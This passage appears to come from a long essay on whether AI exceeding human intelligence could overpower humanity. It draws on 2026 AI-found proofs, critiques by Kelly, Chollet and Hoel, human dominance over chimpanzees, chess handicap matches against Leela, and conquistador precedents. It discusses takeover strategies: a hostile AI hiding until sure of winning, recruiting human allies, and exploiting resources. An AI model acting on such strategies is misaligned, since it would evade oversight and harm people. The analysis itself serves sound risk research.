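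The most famous result is also the best checked. On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code, and nobody has read it in full. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. By then dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several programs had checked the proof itself.

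If these results stand, there was a lot of room above what mathematicians had managed alone. It is less clear what kind of advantage AI has. The Yang–Mills proof builds on work that Tadeusz Balaban did in the 1980s, and the physicist Edward Witten says in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* that ten Balabans would have finished it by the 1990s. That sounds like the advantage of having more mathematicians. Witten guesses that the other half of the problem, which has no similar earlier work to build on, is still "pretty far off".

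The Riemann proof looks more like an advantage in quality, at least in part. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Alpöge chose the approach, but he says that Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps that he doesn't yet fully understand. His choice of approach was still an important human contribution. How much people contributed to the Navier–Stokes proof is in dispute. Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had drawn on drafts that he and Alpöge kept in its coding tool, and OpenAI denies that it did.

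The public also hears mostly about successes. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it told its agents in September to try all six open Millennium problems. A week later, the company announced a solution to one.

### An uneven profile

Systems that can find such proofs are much worse at explaining them. Buckmaster told Scientific American that when language models described his and Alpöge's earlier work in English, the result was barely readable, and the two men had to work through it step by step to understand it.

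Part of the reason may be that Lean can reliably check a proof, while nothing comparable exists for an explanation. An AI can try thousands of flawed proofs and keep the one that passes. Other achievements that Genewein and colleagues list are also easy to check, such as translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. But no program can certify a negotiating strategy in advance, and the other side may not allow a second attempt. Results in mathematics are therefore better evidence about programming than about politics, even if both turn out to have just as much room above human ability.

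### Kelly: intelligence is not one quantity

Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the magazine *Wired*, argues in *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017) that the idea of exceeding human intelligence is confused. He complains that technical people draw intelligence as a line rising from small animals to geniuses, as if it were a single quantity like loudness. He says intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. Mind Matters' *Superintelligent AI Is Still a Myth* (2020) repeats his example of squirrels, which remember where they buried hundreds of nuts and would easily beat a Nobel laureate at finding them.

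Kelly is right that intelligence has many dimensions, but his conclusion doesn't follow. An adult is smarter than a three-year-old because the adult is ahead on nearly all of them, even though the child may pick up a foreign accent more easily. When two minds each lead on many dimensions, which one is smarter depends on which dimensions matter. For AI risk, the dimensions that matter are those that help an agent predict and influence the world. *There are no free lunches* points out that an AI could lead on these whether or not anyone calls it more intelligent.

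Kelly also asks what evidence there is that people aren't already at the limit: "Why can't we be at the maximum?" In 2017 this was a fair question outside games and calculation. The mathematical results now show that we aren't at the maximum in one important intellectual skill, and biology gives reasons to expect the same for others. *There are no free lunches* lists several limits on the human brain. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, thinking uses a lot of energy, and if neurons were much smaller they would start to fire at random. None of these limits applies to a data centre. That doesn't tell us how high the maximum is, but it would be a strange coincidence if brains constrained by childbirth and diet had already reached it.

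### Chollet: intelligence depends on its surroundings

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, made a different objection in a 2017 essay on why an intelligence explosion is impossible. In his own summary, which Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet says that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He says that a brain is one part of a system that includes a body, other people and a culture, that most of what we call human intelligence is in our civilisation, and that our environment, not our brains, currently holds us back. If so, putting a better brain in the same surroundings would achieve little.

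Chollet's argument about the body has held up worst. Mind Matters (2018) quotes him saying that the brain has built-in assumptions about having hands, a mouth and moving eyes, which human intelligence needs to take control of the body. That may well be true of infants, but Claude was able to work on the Riemann hypothesis without a body.

His argument about culture is stronger. No one would have proved much alone on an island, and OpenAI's model needed Balaban. But much of civilisation's knowledge is written down, and AI models train on that writing, so they start with more of it than any one person could read. If intelligence is mostly in the culture, a machine that can absorb so much of it has a considerable advantage.

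Whether the environment is the bottleneck depends on the task. Mathematicians had the published literature on prime numbers for decades but couldn't prove the Riemann hypothesis until Alpöge worked with a new kind of mind, which suggests that thinking had been the bottleneck. Chollet's point is much stronger where progress depends on new measurements.

Chollet had mocked people who treat intelligence as a superpower that gives its owners almost supernatural control over their surroundings. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky replied that this description fits humans as a chimpanzee would see them. His reply answers the mockery but not Chollet's claim about culture.

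### Hoel: no free lunch

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel argued in 2017 that people can define a superintelligence but can't build one. He drew on the "no free lunch" theorems of David Wolpert and William Macready, which concern methods of searching for good options. For any two methods a and b that never try the same option twice,

$$\sum_{f} P(d_m \mid f, m, a) = \sum_{f} P(d_m \mid f, m, b)$$

Here f is a problem, which assigns a score to every option, m is the number of options tried, and d<sub>m</sub> is the list of scores found. The sum is over every possible problem. The two methods do equally well on average across all of them, so a method that does better on some problems must do worse on others.

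Suppose there are four boxes in a row, each either empty or holding a coin, which makes 16 possible arrangements. Ann and Bob both open the first box. If it holds a coin, Ann opens the box next to it and Bob opens the one at the far end. The first box holds a coin in eight arrangements. Ann and Bob each find a second coin in four of those.

If coins tend to lie side by side, as gold deposits often do, Ann's method is better. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which counts every arrangement equally, whereas in the world some arrangements are more likely than others. A reply in *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, an online discussion of Chollet's essay, makes this point and adds that no intelligence would be possible in a universe where every outcome was equally likely. The theorem would apply to people too, so if it ruled out a machine that is generally better than people,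 it would also rule out people being generally better than random guessing.

One agent can be better overall when some problems count for more than others. Legg and Hutter's formula gives more weight to simple environments. Genewein and colleagues describe AIXI, the theoretical agent that scores highest on this formula. No computer can run AIXI exactly, and a more specialised program can still beat it on a particular test.

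Hoel accepts that the theorems assume all problems count equally, and bases his case on the broader principle that getting better at one thing makes a mind worse at something else. He compares a superintelligence to an organism that is fitter than every other species in every habitat. Some savants, who combine an extraordinary talent with severe difficulties in other areas, seem to illustrate the same trade-off.

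*There are no free lunches* replies that in most people mental abilities rise and fall together, and that savants are rare. This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Households that spend more on food also tend to spend more on clothes, even though money spent on one can't be spent on the other. Richer households can spend more on both because they have more money, and an AI's computing power can grow in a way that a brain's can't. With ten times a specialist's computing power, a general system could give each of ten skills as much as the specialist gives to one. It could also run some copies as temporary specialists and pause them when the job was done.

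With equal budgets, a specialist will probably still beat a generalist at the specialist's own task. According to *There are no free lunches*, Kelly and Hoel conclude from this that people could always build narrow AIs to beat a general one. That might work if the defenders know in advance which task will decide the contest. But a general AI could also use narrow programs, just as a poor chess player with a good chess program can beat a grandmaster. The defenders would therefore also need enough computing power to keep their own programs ahead.

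## What human dominance over other animals shows

The possibility of intelligence beyond the human level matters for risk only if such intelligence would bring influence over the world. People most often cite the history of our species as evidence that it would.

Humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor about 6 million years ago. We share more of our DNA with chimpanzees than with any other living thing, according to SAPIENS, an anthropology magazine. The two genomes differ at about one letter in a hundred where geneticists can line them up. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) writes that "relatively minor changes in brain size and neurological organization" led to a great leap in mental ability. He also mentions upright posture and opposable thumbs, but treats the brain as crucial. Chimpanzees are faster and stronger than people, as Clearer Thinking's *Why don't chimps run the world?*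 (2023) points out, so speed and strength can't explain why humans became dominant.

The survival of wild chimpanzees now depends on what people decide about forests and hunting. Bostrom expects humans to end up in a similar position. The Oxford Martin School (2014), where he worked, summarized his argument in *Superintelligence* as saying that the survival of many animal species now depends more on what people do than on what the animals do, and that ours would depend in the same way on what a superintelligence did.

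This argument combines two claims: that people control the future of chimpanzees because of a difference between individual human and chimpanzee brains, and that a machine could have the same kind of advantage over people. Critics dispute both claims.

### Four times the brain

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) says the human brain is around four times the size of a chimpanzee's and uses roughly 20% of the body's energy. He argues from this energy use that extra thinking kept benefiting our ancestors. A mutation might let a brain do its usual work on 19% of the body's energy. If more thinking were of little use, individuals whose bodies used the spare 1% for something else, such as fighting infection, would do better, and brains would shrink over the generations. Our ancestors' brains grew instead, so he concludes that better-designed brains made it worth having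 even more brain.

Yudkowsky also sees no sign that each advance was much harder than the last. Evolution didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it took to get from the ape-like *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He admits that this comparison is very oversimplified, but it counts against the idea that every small gain in intelligence must be far harder to achieve than the one before.

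The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suspects that such a wall exists higher up. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of Bostrom's book, quotes him as saying that growing complexity may hold back both AI research and human intelligence. Bengio thinks this could explain why whales and elephants aren't superintelligent despite having bigger brains than ours. Whales are a weak example, because brain size alone may matter little. Yudkowsky himself thinks most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees lies in how their brains work. But fossils can't rule out a wall just above the human level, because no hominid got further than we did. The mathematical results of 2026 are better evidence on that point.

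Yudkowsky's argument is also about the number of surviving descendants, and an animal can have many of those but little power over anything else. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than people have now, and Yudkowsky infers that there has been no strong selection for larger brains in very recent evolutionary history, even though human power grew most in that period.

### Growth without better brains

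A commenter on the online post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* gives a rough timeline. *Homo sapiens* appeared around 200,000 years ago, farming about 12,000 years ago, the earliest known city 9,000 years ago and writing perhaps 5,000 years ago. By those dates, our species has spent 94% of its existence without farms, and the industrial age covers little more than the last 0.1%.

According to Bostrom, a few hundred thousand years ago human productive capacity took about a million years to grow enough to support another million people at subsistence level. By 5000 BC this took two centuries, and today the world economy grows by that much every ninety minutes. Genes change too slowly to explain this acceleration. *Trust and Cooperation* takes the dramatic changes of the last 10,000 years or so as a sign that culture was evolving and that it can evolve much faster than biology.

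In a passage quoted under the same post, David Chapman, who wrote *Better without AI*, says that for hundreds of thousands of years humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees. He thinks the gains since the industrial revolution almost certainly didn't come from greater innate intelligence. If so, human dominance is poor evidence of what a better brain can do.

Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, sets out this objection most fully. He argues that modern people, unlike chimpanzees, can think and communicate in symbolic language and improve technology from one generation to the next. Language allowed people to build up technology, and inventions such as books and telescopes then improved their knowledge. Early humans presumably had much the same potential to learn science, but nobody around them could teach it. Vinding concludes that human dominance came mainly from interactions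 between people.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich made the best-known case for this view in *The Secret of Our Success*. According to a reader's summary under the chimpanzee post, the book describes European explorers who died where hunter-gatherers knew how to survive, and isolated groups that became too small to maintain complex skills and forgot how to make things such as boats.

*The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* includes another of his examples, bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Long soaking and toasting make it safe to eat. A clever cook might skip some of this work and find that the food tasted fine, but people can't taste the small doses of cyanide that do serious harm over time. A cook who followed tradition without understanding it would do better than one who trusted her own reasoning.

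An invented model shows how keeping knowledge can matter more than finding it. Suppose each generation passes on a share r of what it knows and adds an amount a of new knowledge. Its total knowledge eventually settles at

$$K = \frac{a}{1 - r}$$

A species that passes on a tenth of its knowledge to each new generation ends up with about 1.1 generations' worth of discoveries, while one that passes on 99% ends up with 100, even if its members are no more inventive. A larger population would also make more discoveries per generation.

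### Apes and small children

If culture made the difference, young children should be much better than apes at learning from others, but not necessarily at dealing with objects. If humans simply had more general intelligence, children should be better at both. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested these predictions in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* by giving the same tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half, who could talk but had not yet gone to school. Some tasks involved objects, such as tracking a hidden reward as it moved or using a stick to reach one. Others involved people, such as following someone's gaze or solving a puzzle after watching a demonstration.

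The children and the chimpanzees each got about 68% of the trials with objects right, and the orangutans got about 59%. On the social tasks, the children got about 74% right and the apes got 33 to 36%. The chimpanzees did better than the children at adding quantities and at using a stick.

The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children had most of their development ahead of them, so their equal scores on tasks with objects don't mean that adults of the two species are equally clever. Later studies with the same tasks raise doubts about what the scores measure. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test*, found that 18 monkeys did about as well as the apes. *The lemur baseline* reports that lemurs did worse than the apes on tasks about space but matched them on the social tasks, even though a chimpanzee's brain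 is more than 200 times the size of a mouse lemur's. If the tasks often fail to distinguish chimpanzees from lemurs, equal scores are weak evidence that two species think equally well.

The children's lead on the social tasks is harder to explain away because it was large and appeared on five of the six tasks. It supports the view that people are unusually good at learning from each other from an early age, but it doesn't show that this is their only mental advantage.

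### The capacity for culture

Learning from others is something a brain does, and intelligence in the broad sense includes learning. So people who credit culture for human dominance haven't shown that intelligence was unimportant. Bostrom likewise says that changes in the brain let humans accumulate knowledge over the generations far better than other species.

Yudkowsky imagines engineers using brain implants to copy skills from one chimpanzee to another. He has a defender of individual intelligence say that the chimpanzees would probably never understand linear algebra, even in a million years. The apes in the 2007 study provide a rough real-world test of this idea. They had grown up in close contact with their human caregivers, yet they did not pick up human culture. The children in the study had been talking for about a year. Nobody had raised the apes like human children, so the two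 groups had different opportunities, but it is hard to believe that better schooling would have closed the gap.

Human power depends on brains and culture together, as a field's area depends on its length and width, so the two contributions can't be separated. It makes more sense to ask what happens when only one of them changes. Over the last 10,000 years, brains stayed much the same while knowledge grew, and human power grew enormously. Apes that live among people are surrounded by that knowledge but can't make much use of it.

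Culture also began long before modern brains existed. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* traces it over the last 3.3 million years. The reader's summary of Henrich describes a feedback loop in which better food preparation allowed smaller stomachs and bigger brains, and bigger brains allowed more culture. Migliano and Vinicius (2022) argue in *The origins of human cumulative culture* that teaching, accurate copying and other skills behind culture evolved as adaptations to the social life of hunter-gatherers. Researchers haven't settled on one account, and *Through Time and Across Traits* includes the cultural explanation among several theories of human evolution.

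This long history also makes Chapman's claim look exaggerated. Before anyone farmed, people with fire and stone tools had spread to every continent except Antarctica, while chimpanzees remained in Africa. Early humans were weak compared with us, but they were already doing things no other ape could.

### Machines that start with human culture

An AI doesn't have to build a culture from nothing, since it trains on human writing and its copies can pool what they learn. A commenter on the chimpanzee post points out that if someone had magically had today's hardware and code in 1950, they might not have been able to train a very useful model, because there was no internet to train it on.

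But people have that culture too, which is Vinding's main reason for rejecting the comparison. Humanity went from having no science to having a great deal, and he calls this a "zero-to-one difference" that nobody can repeat. Astronomers can already predict the movements of the planets very accurately, so a superintelligence could improve the predictions only slightly. Biologists can discover evolution by natural selection only once. If most of the benefit came from having culture at all, an AI might use knowledge far better than we do and still have a smaller lead over us than we have over apes.

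Yudkowsky considered both sides of this objection in 2013. People can't transfer a complete skill from one mind to another, or make thousands of Einsteins who read each other's thoughts, so humanity might be only 1% of the way over the threshold, with most of the gains still to come. But that first 1% might already have brought most of the benefit.

The model shows why this is hard to settle by argument. Raising r from 0.1 to 0.99 eventually brings the total to 100 generations' worth of knowledge, and raising it again to 0.999 brings the total to 1,000, so the small second increase adds more than the first. These totals take a long time to reach, though. If two species start with nothing, after 100 generations the one with an r of 0.999 has about 95 generations' worth and the one with an r of 0.99 has about 63. A hundred human generations take about 2,500 years. If an AI could train its successor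 in six months, a hundred AI generations would take 50 years.

Yudkowsky gives the historical example of the printing press, asking why it seemed to bring even greater returns if speech and writing had already brought most of the benefit. Printing was only one of many causes of the industrial revolution, which came about three centuries later, so the example can't show how much a further improvement in sharing knowledge is worth. Yet Vinding himself says that the human leap unfolded gradually over thousands of years and kept accelerating in recent centuries, which sounds more like a long process that may not be over than a single step from zero to one.

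He is more convincing when he argues that people could understand a superintelligence in general terms. He quotes Hanson, who says goldfish fail to understand us because they seem incapable of any abstract thought. People can think abstractly, and they know a good deal about computers, economics and evolution that would apply to an AI.

But one can understand an opponent in general terms and still lose to it, as Vinding's own chess figures show. A beginner's rating is about 300, Magnus Carlsen's record is 2882, and a perfect machine's might be around 3600. Vinding uses these numbers to argue that the best human is much closer to perfection than to a beginner. Yet someone 700 points behind, roughly the gap between Carlsen and the perfect machine, can expect to score only about 1.5% against the stronger player. Even if the gap between AI and people were much smaller than the gap between people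 and apes, it could still decide a contest that depended on thinking.

People and AI systems could also come to share less of their culture. People can keep up with an AI's discoveries only if they can learn them, and some computer-generated proofs are already too long for anyone to read in full. If AI systems made many discoveries that only they could use, people would benefit less from having started with the same books as the AI systems.

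### A sample of one

Humans are only one example of a cleverer species living alongside less clever ones, and a post about chimpanzees considers another. Chimpanzees share their forests with leopards, which often kill them. The post's author, who admits to not being an expert, knows of no general pattern in which the cleverest animal in an area controls it or is safe from the others. Human dominance therefore looks more like the result of passing some threshold than the top of a steady scale. An AI might pass another threshold, but the author sees no reason to be 90% confident of that.

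Human history shows that intelligence is useful for more than things like chess and mathematics. Humans have unimpressive bodies, yet they gained control over the future of stronger animals, which could neither understand what was happening nor prevent it. This single case shows that a mental advantage can have this effect, but we can't infer from it how large the advantage has to be, or how often a smaller one makes little difference.

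Human dominance is also a poor guide to timing. Humans were cleverer than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years before the survival of chimpanzees came to depend on them. Bostrom reports Hanson's estimates that the world economy doubled every 224,000 years when people were hunter-gatherers, every 909 years once they farmed, and every 6.3 years in the industrial era. Another speed-up on that scale would cut the doubling time to about two weeks. Bostrom doesn't place much weight on the pattern, and two speed-ups are very little to extrapolate from. Neither speed-up required better brains, which supports the cultural account. Yudkowsky argues, more worryingly, that people achieved all this growth without being able to use their discoveries to enlarge or speed up their brains, whereas an AI could use its discoveries to improve its own hardware and software.

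The comparison is also between whole species. No single human ever overpowered the chimpanzees, so their fate is poor evidence that a single AI would overpower humanity. Brundage quotes Hanson, who doubts that one project could improve its AI much faster than the rest of the world. Hanson thinks that intelligence consists of many separate mental skills, with "no one place to improve it". Human history suggests that a large population of AI systems that learn from each other would be more dangerous than a single AI.

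Finally, people are building AI deliberately, whereas chimpanzees had no part in designing humans. Bostrom thinks this difference gives us the advantage of the first move. Vinding objects to the comparison, but says his objections are no reason to be complacent about AI.

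## Whether better thinking can make up for fewer resources

A new AI would own no land or factories and command no soldiers, and even the computers it ran on would belong to someone else. People would start with almost all the resources, so whether an AI could overcome human resistance depends partly on how far greater intelligence can make up for having fewer of them.

Chess players can measure how many missing pieces better thinking can make up for, because a strong player can remove one or more of their pieces before the game to give a weaker opponent a chance. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe superior intelligence in the same way. The further Magnus Carlsen is ahead of you, the more pieces he has to give up for an even game.

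### Relative efficiency

Yudkowsky and Soares also define being so far ahead of an opponent that they can't count on you to make mistakes. Their main example is the stock market. An uncle buys shares in Nintendo because he liked playing Super Mario and expects the company to make a lot of money. But the people who sell him the shares at $14.81 also know about Super Mario. If nobody in finance did, the first fund to find out would buy shares and push the price up until the discovery was no longer worth anything. Traders compete over milliseconds to do this, so the price already reflects what the uncle knows by the time he buys.

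The price may still be wrong, but he can't tell whether it is too high or too low. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relative efficiency, and it has two forms. Alice is *epistemically efficient* relative to Bob in some domain if Bob can't predict any of the ways in which her predictions are mistaken. She is *instrumentally efficient* relative to him if he can't predict any of the ways in which her choices fail to serve her goals. For a numerical estimate, the first form amounts roughly to

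$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,x - a \mid I_B\,] = 0$$

where x is the true value, a is Alice's estimate and I<sub>B</sub> is everything Bob knows. As far as Bob can tell, her errors average out to zero, although any single estimate may be far off.

Carlsen's chess is an example of the second form. He is instrumentally efficient relative to most players, so they should doubt their own analysis when one of his moves looks bad. He isn't efficient relative to Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, which can find better moves.

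Neither form of efficiency requires perfection. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine aliens with thousands of years more science than we have, trying to state the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun. The aliens would get the exact number wrong, but it would be silly to expect their answer to be 10% too low because they forgot how light hydrogen atoms are, since if we can think of that, so can they. Efficiency also has exceptions. Some friends of Yudkowsky and Soares made money by working out the effect of COVID lockdowns on share prices before the market did.

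An efficient player can still lose. A chess program with only its king left may choose the best available move every time and lose to a careful beginner. If Alice is efficient relative to Bob, he has reason not to plan on her blundering, but he may have enough pieces to win even if she doesn't.

### What an extra piece is worth

Chess players have ratings on the Elo scale, which is based on their results against each other. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, the higher-rated player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

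$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

A lead of 400 points gives the stronger player an expected score of 1/(1 + 0.1), or 0.91, per game, so the weaker player can expect about nine points from a hundred games. A lead of 800 gives 1/(1 + 0.01), or 0.99, and the weaker player can expect about one point.

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal tested how far extra pieces could close a much larger gap. He put his own rating at about 1100 and Stockfish 14's at 3549, which gave him about one chance in 1.3 million of winning without extra pieces. With an extra queen, he won nine games out of ten. With two extra bishops, he won about half. An extra rook helped much less, because a rook starts in the corner and does little until late in the game. With the rook, he needed about 20 games to get a draw and another 30 to get a win.

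He tried to avoid gross blunders and exchange pieces whenever he could. On the usual count, in which a queen is worth nine points and a pawn one, he started with 39 points against 30. Exchanging all the bishops and knights would leave him with 27 against 18, which would increase his lead from 30% to 50% and give the program fewer pieces to set traps with.

titotal was answering Robert Miles, who had compared a fight between humanity and an AGI to a game between an amateur and a grandmaster. Miles thought there was no point in going into the details, because one can't expect to beat a superior opponent. An amateur with an extra queen can.

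An extra piece is worth more to stronger players, however. titotal quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who estimates that an extra knight makes up for about 1,000 rating points when the weaker player is an international master, the title below grandmaster. It makes up for about 600 points when Kaufman, rated 2400, plays a student rated 1800, and for only about 200 between players rated 1100 and 900. Weak players lose pieces by accident so often that one more or less hardly matters. Similarly, counting people's resources would overstate their chances against an AI if they couldn't coordinate well enough to use those resources.

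### Programs built to play from behind

Stockfish isn't designed for playing a queen down, because it looks for the move that does best against the strongest reply, and from such a position every move loses to that reply. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* uses rock-paper-scissors to explain the alternative, which is to exploit the opponent's habits. Nobody can exploit a player who chooses at random, but that player doesn't exploit anyone else either. If an opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, random play wins a third of the rounds and loses a third, while always playing paper wins half and loses a quarter.

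Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program, now has versions that play this way when they start with a piece missing. Kaufman (2025), who works on them, says in the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* that looking further ahead can make them play worse. A deep search rates every move as hopeless, so the program picks the one that would hold out longest against a perfect opponent. A shallower search allows moves that a perfect opponent would punish but a person probably won't. So when Leela starts without its queen, it examines only about 800 positions per move.

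Training a network specially for games with a handicap made a large difference. In March 2024, an early version of Leela Chess Zero played grandmaster David Navara without one of its knights and lost by 7 points to 3. In December, with the specially trained network, it won six games, drew seven and lost one against Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost identical to Navara's, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025).

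Several other results show how much depends on the missing piece. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) describes a match against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. Hikaru Nakamura, among the best in the world at fast chess, played one match with an extra knight (Kaufman, *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, 2025) and one with an extra rook (Kaufman, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, 2025). Joel Benjamin, a three-time US champion, had played hundreds of practice games by January 2025, when Kaufman posted Benjamin's scores in the forum thread about his match. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) covers an event with prize money for 19 strong players, none of them grandmasters.

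In the table, "3 + 2" means that the human had three minutes for the whole game plus two seconds for each move.

| Piece Leela gave up | Human's time | Opponent | Leela's share of the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 3 + 2 | Nakamura | 88% |
| Knight | 10 + 3 | Benjamin | 90% |
| Knight | 15 + 10 | Lenderman | 83% |
| Rook | 3 + 2 | Nakamura | 68% |
| Rook | 10 + 3 | Benjamin | 72% |
| Rook | 90 + 30 | Jerusalem players, average rating 2166 | 71% |
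| Queen | 10 + 3 | Benjamin | 6% |

Benjamin's scores are the easiest to compare, because he played with all three handicaps and the same amount of time. Turning the Elo formula round gives the rating lead that each score implies:

$$d = 400 \, \log_{10} \frac{E}{1 - E}$$

With a knight missing, Leela played as if it were about 375 rating points stronger than Benjamin. With a rook missing, its lead was about 165 points, and with a queen missing, it was about 480 points behind. Giving up a queen instead of a knight therefore lowered its performance by roughly 850 points. These figures are approximate because the developers kept changing the program while Benjamin practised. They still show that an extra knight isn't enough for a grandmaster with ten minutes to beat Leela, but an extra queen is easily enough.

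An extra queen may not be enough to win when there is less time to think. Nakamura is much stronger than Benjamin, but he only drew his own match with an extra queen at bullet chess, where each player has a minute or two.

### The clock

More thinking time helps the side with the extra piece, because it benefits the weaker player much more than the stronger one, according to *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*. When Benjamin agreed to play Leela (Lc0) in a slow match in which he had an extra knight, he thought an hour would be as good as 90 minutes, since he mostly had to check that he hadn't overlooked anything. Leela did poorly on the first day and won the rest of the match by one game.

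The Jerusalem event gives a rough idea of how much thinking time matters. In games with 3 minutes plus 2 seconds a move, Leela gave a rook to grandmasters from the world's top 50, whose ratings averaged 2714. It won 39 games, drew 11 and lost 9, about as well as a player rated 2909 would do on equal terms. In Jerusalem the humans had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, about 25 times as much for a game of 40 moves, and Leela performed like a player rated 2321. The humans' extra time lowered Leela's performance by almost 600 rating points.

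Even so, players with an extra rook and plenty of time could lose. The Leela Chess Zero project checked the players' moves with Stockfish and found that nobody had won with an accuracy below 97%, while some had lost with 90 to 92%. Leela kept the position complicated, and most opponents eventually missed something.

In 2026 Leela Chess Zero's developers offered $300 to the first strong titled player who could make a winning score over 30 games with a queen against a knight. Their *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best at fast chess, did it, by 20 points to 14. By then the developers had added one second per move, because Leela had taken over 86% of the points in the first 300 games. Xiong said that practising against the version that plays without a queen had helped.

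Online scores probably overstate Leela's strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people stop playing, or choose a harder handicap, once they start winning, and that they copy Leela's fast pace and so play worse than usual. Leela still did well in the Jerusalem games, which avoid both problems.

For AI risk, these results suggest that ability can overcome a disadvantage that looks decisive, provided it isn't too large and the other side has to hurry. They don't show whether humanity's advantage over an AI would be comparable to an extra knight or an extra queen. Leela's developers could also test each version many times against programs that imitate grandmasters, and drop openings that people had learned to beat. An AI could rehearse only parts of a conflict with humanity, such as breaking into a copy of a computer system.

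titotal mentions differences that point both ways. Secret information, new technology and betrayal would all help the cleverer side in a real conflict, and chess has none of them. But an AI would depend on people for its electricity and computers, and it is hard to outthink a missile that is already on its way to your server farm. A reader replied that a hostile AI wouldn't reveal itself until it was sure of winning, so people might never get to use their advantage. That would make the start of the conflict the decisive part, and people would have a chance to find the AI while it was still weak.

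### Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532 with fewer than 200. Daniel Kokotajlo uses both conquests, along with Afonso de Albuquerque's capture of Indian Ocean ports for Portugal, to argue in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (AI Impacts, 2020) that a group can take over without first being more powerful than everyone else combined. He says he isn't a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said he had since read some histories and hadn't changed his overall view.

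Disease did much of the damage in the Americas. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital before the final siege, and the Spaniards hadn't planned it. In *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, a list of guesses made before further reading, Kokotajlo expected to find that disease had helped Pizarro mainly by reducing the number of native troops and setting off a civil war, both of which would have been lucky for him.

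Disease didn't help the Portuguese in Asia, and Albuquerque still captured several important ports by 1513, usually with only about a thousand European soldiers. So disease can't explain all three cases. But a fleet with cannon can take a port without conquering the country behind it, which makes Albuquerque's success less surprising than the other two.

Cortés had five hundred Spaniards against an empire of millions, but most of the soldiers who besieged the Aztec capital with him were from Tlaxcala and other peoples who had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs. In *The Aztec Empire*, Gardiner therefore studies the empire's fall as a case of defection. Recruiting these allies took skill, but Cortés could do it only because the Aztecs already had so many enemies.

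Technology mattered as well. Kokotajlo guessed that steel armour was the most important, followed by horses, steel weapons and guns, though he put only a 20% chance on that order being right. An AI wouldn't start with a comparable advantage, because people would have the same technology. It would have to invent something better and then get it built.

That leaves strategy. Both Cortés and Pizarro seized the ruler of the empire they were invading, which paralysed much larger forces for a time. It's hard to judge from the conquerors' accounts how clever this was. Gardiner says that the Spanish sources made the native peoples seem childlike to justify the conquest, and such writers would probably make their own side look brilliant. Famous victories are also a biased sample, because they leave out failures like the expedition of Pánfilo de Narváez, who led about 300 men into Florida in 1528,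 only four of whom reached Mexico.

Kokotajlo's cases refute the idea that a small group can't win unless it starts out stronger than all its opponents combined. They are weaker evidence about intelligence, because the Spaniards had the same kind of brain as the people they conquered. The Spaniards' advantages were better equipment, immunity to some diseases and experience of earlier conquests in the Caribbean. Their recruitment of allies applies most directly to AI. Unlike a chess player, who can't persuade the other side's pieces to defect, an AI might find many people willing to work with it against their rivals, and it could then use these allies' resources.

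### Long plans in an unpredictable world

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that ability is worth much less in the kind of contest that would decide who runs the world. They call a goal short-term if people can judge the result on its own merits as soon as it is finished, as with a bridge design, a program or a scientific paper. They also count winning a chess game as short-term. The strategy of a company or a country is long-term, because nobody can judge it with confidence until it has been carried out.

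Barak and Edelman accept that AI will surpass people at many short-term tasks and, for the sake of argument, that someone may build an AI that makes long-term plans. But they say that AI's opponents would be people equipped with powerful short-term AI. They imagine two competing firms, one run entirely by AI and the other with a human chief executive and AI engineers, and doubt that the first would have much of an advantage.

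Their main reason is that the future becomes harder to predict the further ahead one looks, so extra ability helps less. Beyond some point, even the most sophisticated forecast is no better than a simple rule of thumb, just as a weather forecast for a day next year can't improve on the seasonal average.

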